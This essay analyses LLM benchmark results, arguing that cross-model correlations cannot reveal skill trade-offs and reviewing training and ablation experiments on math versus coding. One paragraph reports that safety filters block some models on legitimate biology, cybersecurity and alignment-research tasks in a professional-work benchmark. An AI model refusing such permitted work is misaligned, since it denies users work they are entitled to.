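Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared the indices in May 2026. Claude models scored above their general index in software in most generations, including recent ones, and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap seemed to be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

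By autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile to Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a general index of 166, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, and gives Fable 5.1 a general index of 164 and 167 in software. These gaps of two to four points are about as large as the margin of error on the general index. The values also change as Epoch AI adds data. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1's general index at 166 in October, two points above Lee's figure. Claude's repeated lead in software over several generations is more convincing than any single gap.

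Artificial Analysis, a second testing company, also puts Fable 5.1 ahead in software, by 70 to 67 on the coding index in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Fable 5.1 leads by five points on the company's general index, so its smaller coding lead doesn't show that it specializes in software. Each model also used its own developer's coding tool, so the coding scores partly reflect the tools.

Newer models seem to continue the pattern. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two models as the leaders on the general index in November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested both on 206 tasks from 11 professional fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but Kan and colleagues call Astra "bad at SWE" (software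 engineering). The average field has only about 19 tasks, so results for a single field are imprecise.

The same benchmark shows that a company's policies can look like a difference in ability. Safety filters sometimes block Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores highest in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute mainly to the other companies' refusals. If strict filters lower some models' scores in both biology and cybersecurity, scores on the two will correlate even if they require different skills.

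Claude's weakness in advanced mathematics did not last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores on a new version of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored 88% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, but possibly on the older version, so the revision may account for some of the increase.

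This quick reversal fits Burnham's contingent world and is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between mathematics and software. Claude became much better at mathematics and still led in software. There could still be some trade-off between the two, because Anthropic may have increased its spending on both.

### Choosing strong models makes skills look opposed

Astra and Fable 5.1 have nearly the same general index, so their opposite profiles are not very surprising. If one of two equally strong models is ahead in mathematics, the other has to be ahead somewhere else. Selecting models with similar general capability produces the same effect in larger samples.

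In a hypothetical example, developers train 16 models, one for every combination of scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in coding and mathematics. Coding and mathematics scores therefore have zero correlation across the 16 models. The developers release only the models with an average score of at least 60%.

| Average score | Maths 20% | Maths 40% | Maths 60% | Maths 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 20% | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
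| Coding 40% | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Coding 60% | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Coding 80% | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Among the six models that pass, coding and mathematics correlate at −0.5. A model that is weak in mathematics can pass only if it is strong in coding, and models that are weak in both are missing from the data. Among just the three models that average exactly 60%, the correlation is −1. Selection produces these negative correlations even though training one skill did not harm the other.

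A general factor weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models and the scores follow a bell curve, they correlate at only about 0.2 among the top 10% of models by combined score. If they correlate at 0.5 across all models, the correlation among the top 10% is about −0.3. A comparison of leading models could therefore show a negative correlation between skills that are positively correlated across all models.

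In Krakauer's data, the raw correlations among the five benchmarks are all positive, so differences in general ability must outweigh any effect of selection. But selection could have contributed to the apparent decline of his general factor. As competition increased in 2024, models may have had to perform better overall to be worth releasing or testing, which would have narrowed the range of general ability among later models.

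Requiring a minimum number of scores can have a similar effect. Burnham's eight-score minimum favors prominent models, because evaluators run those on more tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard had much looser entry requirements and includes thousands of weak models. Developers could measure the effect directly by adding models they trained but never released.

The selection of benchmarks may also make models look more specialized than they are. Burnham suspects that a new benchmark attracts more attention if top models do badly on it. Popular benchmarks would then correlate less with the general factor than a random set of tests would.

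### Why comparing models can't reveal a trade-off

A training trade-off means that the same model would have been better at one skill, such as coding, if its developer had spent less effort on another, such as mathematics. Correlations between models can't show whether this is true, because models also differ in size, data and budget.

They can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose one developer has a training budget of 100 units and another has 200. Each unit buys one point in either mathematics or coding, so each developer gives up a point in one for every point gained in the other. Each developer makes two models, spending 60% of the budget on mathematics for one and 60% on coding for the other.

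| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget, mostly mathematics | 60 | 40 |
| Smaller budget, mostly coding | 40 | 60 |
| Larger budget, mostly mathematics | 120 | 80 |
| Larger budget, mostly coding | 80 | 120 |

Across the four models, mathematics and coding correlate at +0.43, even though every developer faces a strict trade-off. In the earlier example, the correlation was −0.5 even though there was no trade-off.

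Testing one model before and after additional training avoids most of these problems. Its size and earlier training stay the same, so the new training must have caused any change too large to be noise. The comparison can show interference, in which learning one skill damages another. To measure how much weaker a skill is because the training went to other subjects instead, researchers have to give copies of the same model equal amounts of training, each on a different subject.

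### Training one model only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared a language model before and after training it only on mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 problems.

Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. One imitated solutions with long written reasoning, and another imitated short ones. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and the training strengthened whatever led to a correct final answer.

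The table shows seven of the 12 benchmarks (accuracy in percent):

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
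| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores on all 12 benchmarks, while training the model to imitate long reasoning raised five and lowered seven. The difference was clearest in programming, where training on the same mathematics problems raised the score by 10.9 points with reinforcement learning and lowered it by 7.8 points with imitation. If a conflict between mathematics and programming were built into the transformer, it should not depend so much on the training method.

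MATH and GPQA scores rose together under all three treatments, as expected from Krakauer's reasoning cluster. Under imitation, programming scores fell. If the models in a score matrix varied widely in how much imitation training they had, MATH and GPQA would form a group opposed to coding. The experiment only partly tests his clusters, because it did not include GSM8K or HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench is a much harder programming test than HumanEval.

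Some of the losses don't look like an exchange of one ability for another. Imitation lowered the score even on OlympiadBench, which is a mathematics test. On HaluEval, a model only has to judge whether an answer contains made-up information, so 2.3% is far worse than guessing. The model probably failed to give its judgment in a usable form. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email to a boss, the copy that had imitated long reasoning filled its response with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were solving a mathematics problem.

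Some of the gains have a similar explanation. The original model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a planning test, and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%. Mathematics problems alone are unlikely to have taught the copies to plan that well. The original was a base model, with no training in answering questions, so the copies may have learned mainly how to complete a reply.

ACPBench also distorts Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The model trained to imitate short solutions has an index of 742% for other reasoning tasks, although it became worse at programming and improved by only 6 points on GPQA. Almost all of that 742% comes from ACPBench, where its score rose more than sixfold.

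Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's next-word predictions had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. On prompts from IFEval, the divergence was 0.283 after imitation of short solutions and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. In their survey of more than 20 existing reasoning models, those trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of their other skills. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares models from different developers.

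### Which skills improve together

Reinforcement learning improves some abilities more than others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used it to train models on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, one subject at a time. Training on logic raised accuracy on the logic test to about 97%, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30%. Training on puzzles raised accuracy on the puzzle test to about 30%, and training on other subjects hardly helped. Training on other subjects helped more on the mathematics and science tests.

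If developers train mostly on mathematics and science, this pattern would produce a group factor that includes both but excludes logic puzzles. The researchers suspect that logic and puzzles are rare in pretraining text, which leaves later training less to build on. If so, the groups would depend on the training text as well as on the skills. Effects between subjects were also asymmetric, which a correlation cannot show, and they depended on which subject the model learned first. Two companies could therefore get different profiles by training on the same subjects in a different order.

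*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it word by word. Students trained only on code or science questions generally became better at mathematics, and even prompts about following instructions could pass on mathematical skill. Changing to a teacher of different origin had a larger effect than changing the subject of the questions.

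Distillation can create groups unrelated to benchmark content, because student models are likely to inherit their teacher's profile whatever questions they are trained on.

None of these experiments reproduces the trade-off between stored knowledge and programming under a fixed computing budget. Even when training one skill does not damage another, it can leave the developer with fewer resources to improve the other.

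### Switching off abilities inside a model

Another way to study one model is to disable part of it. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of stored knowledge, and created 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They ranked the model's parameters by their importance to an ability, set the top 1.024% in one type of layer to zero, and ran the model on ten benchmarks. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta.

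Impact is the loss as a share of the model's original margin over guessing. If a model falls from 75% to 50% on a test with four options, the impact is (75 − 50) / (75 − 25), or 0.5. A negative value means the model did better without the ability.

Kim and colleagues found some negative values, which suggests that an irrelevant ability can lower performance. This comes closer to showing a trade-off within a model than any correlation between models could. But setting parameters to zero is much cruder than training, and parameters that matter for one ability may also serve others.

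The ability profiles give little support to the idea that a narrow execution ability underlies GSM8K and HumanEval. GSM8K depended most on stored knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Programming tests drew on the widest range of abilities. The GSM8K result is odd for an arithmetic test, so the method may not separate the abilities as cleanly as their names suggest.

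### Ability tilt in people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human specialization. Thomas Coyle reviews the evidence in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (2018). One study removed *g* from the test scores of 175,000 English students. Their mathematics residuals correlated positively with their mathematics scores and negatively with their verbal scores, and their verbal residuals showed the reverse. In 2007 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard reported that, with *g* removed, verbal ability and mental rotation lay at opposite ends of a single dimension. One interpretation is that people who spend more time on one skill have less time for another.

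The English results can be explained without specialization. The students took verbal, quantitative and non-verbal tests. If three tests all correlate at 0.7 and there is no specialization, subtracting the first component leaves residuals that each correlate at +0.45 with their own test and −0.22 with the other two. The correlations in the study similarly ranged from −0.21 to +0.40.

Other researchers study ability tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two tests, such as mathematics minus verbal, without subtracting *g*. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, argue that correlations between tilts and other variables follow from the correlations of the two original scores. Suppose mathematics correlates at 0.5 with later income, verbal ability correlates at 0.3 with it, and the two abilities correlate at 0.6 with each other. The tilt towards mathematics must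 then correlate with income at (0.5 − 0.3) / √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or 0.22, even if nobody ever practiced mathematics at the expense of reading.

Defenders of tilt replied that it improves predictions even when one of the two scores is already known. Sorjonen and colleagues answered that tilt does this whenever the other score would also improve the predictions. If someone's verbal score is known, their tilt adds exactly the same information as their mathematics score.

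Tilt can still be useful as a description, because an employer could use a tilt profile without knowing how it arose. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* examined 18 kinds of tilt after controlling for *g*. Fourteen were associated with better performance when they matched the job's requirements, and ten of those associations were statistically significant.

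GPT-6 Astra's six-point difference between mathematics and software is also a tilt. It could help a buyer choose a model, but it doesn't show that Astra's strength in mathematics made it worse at software. OpenAI could test that by training two copies of the same earlier model, one with the additional mathematics and one without, and comparing their software scores.
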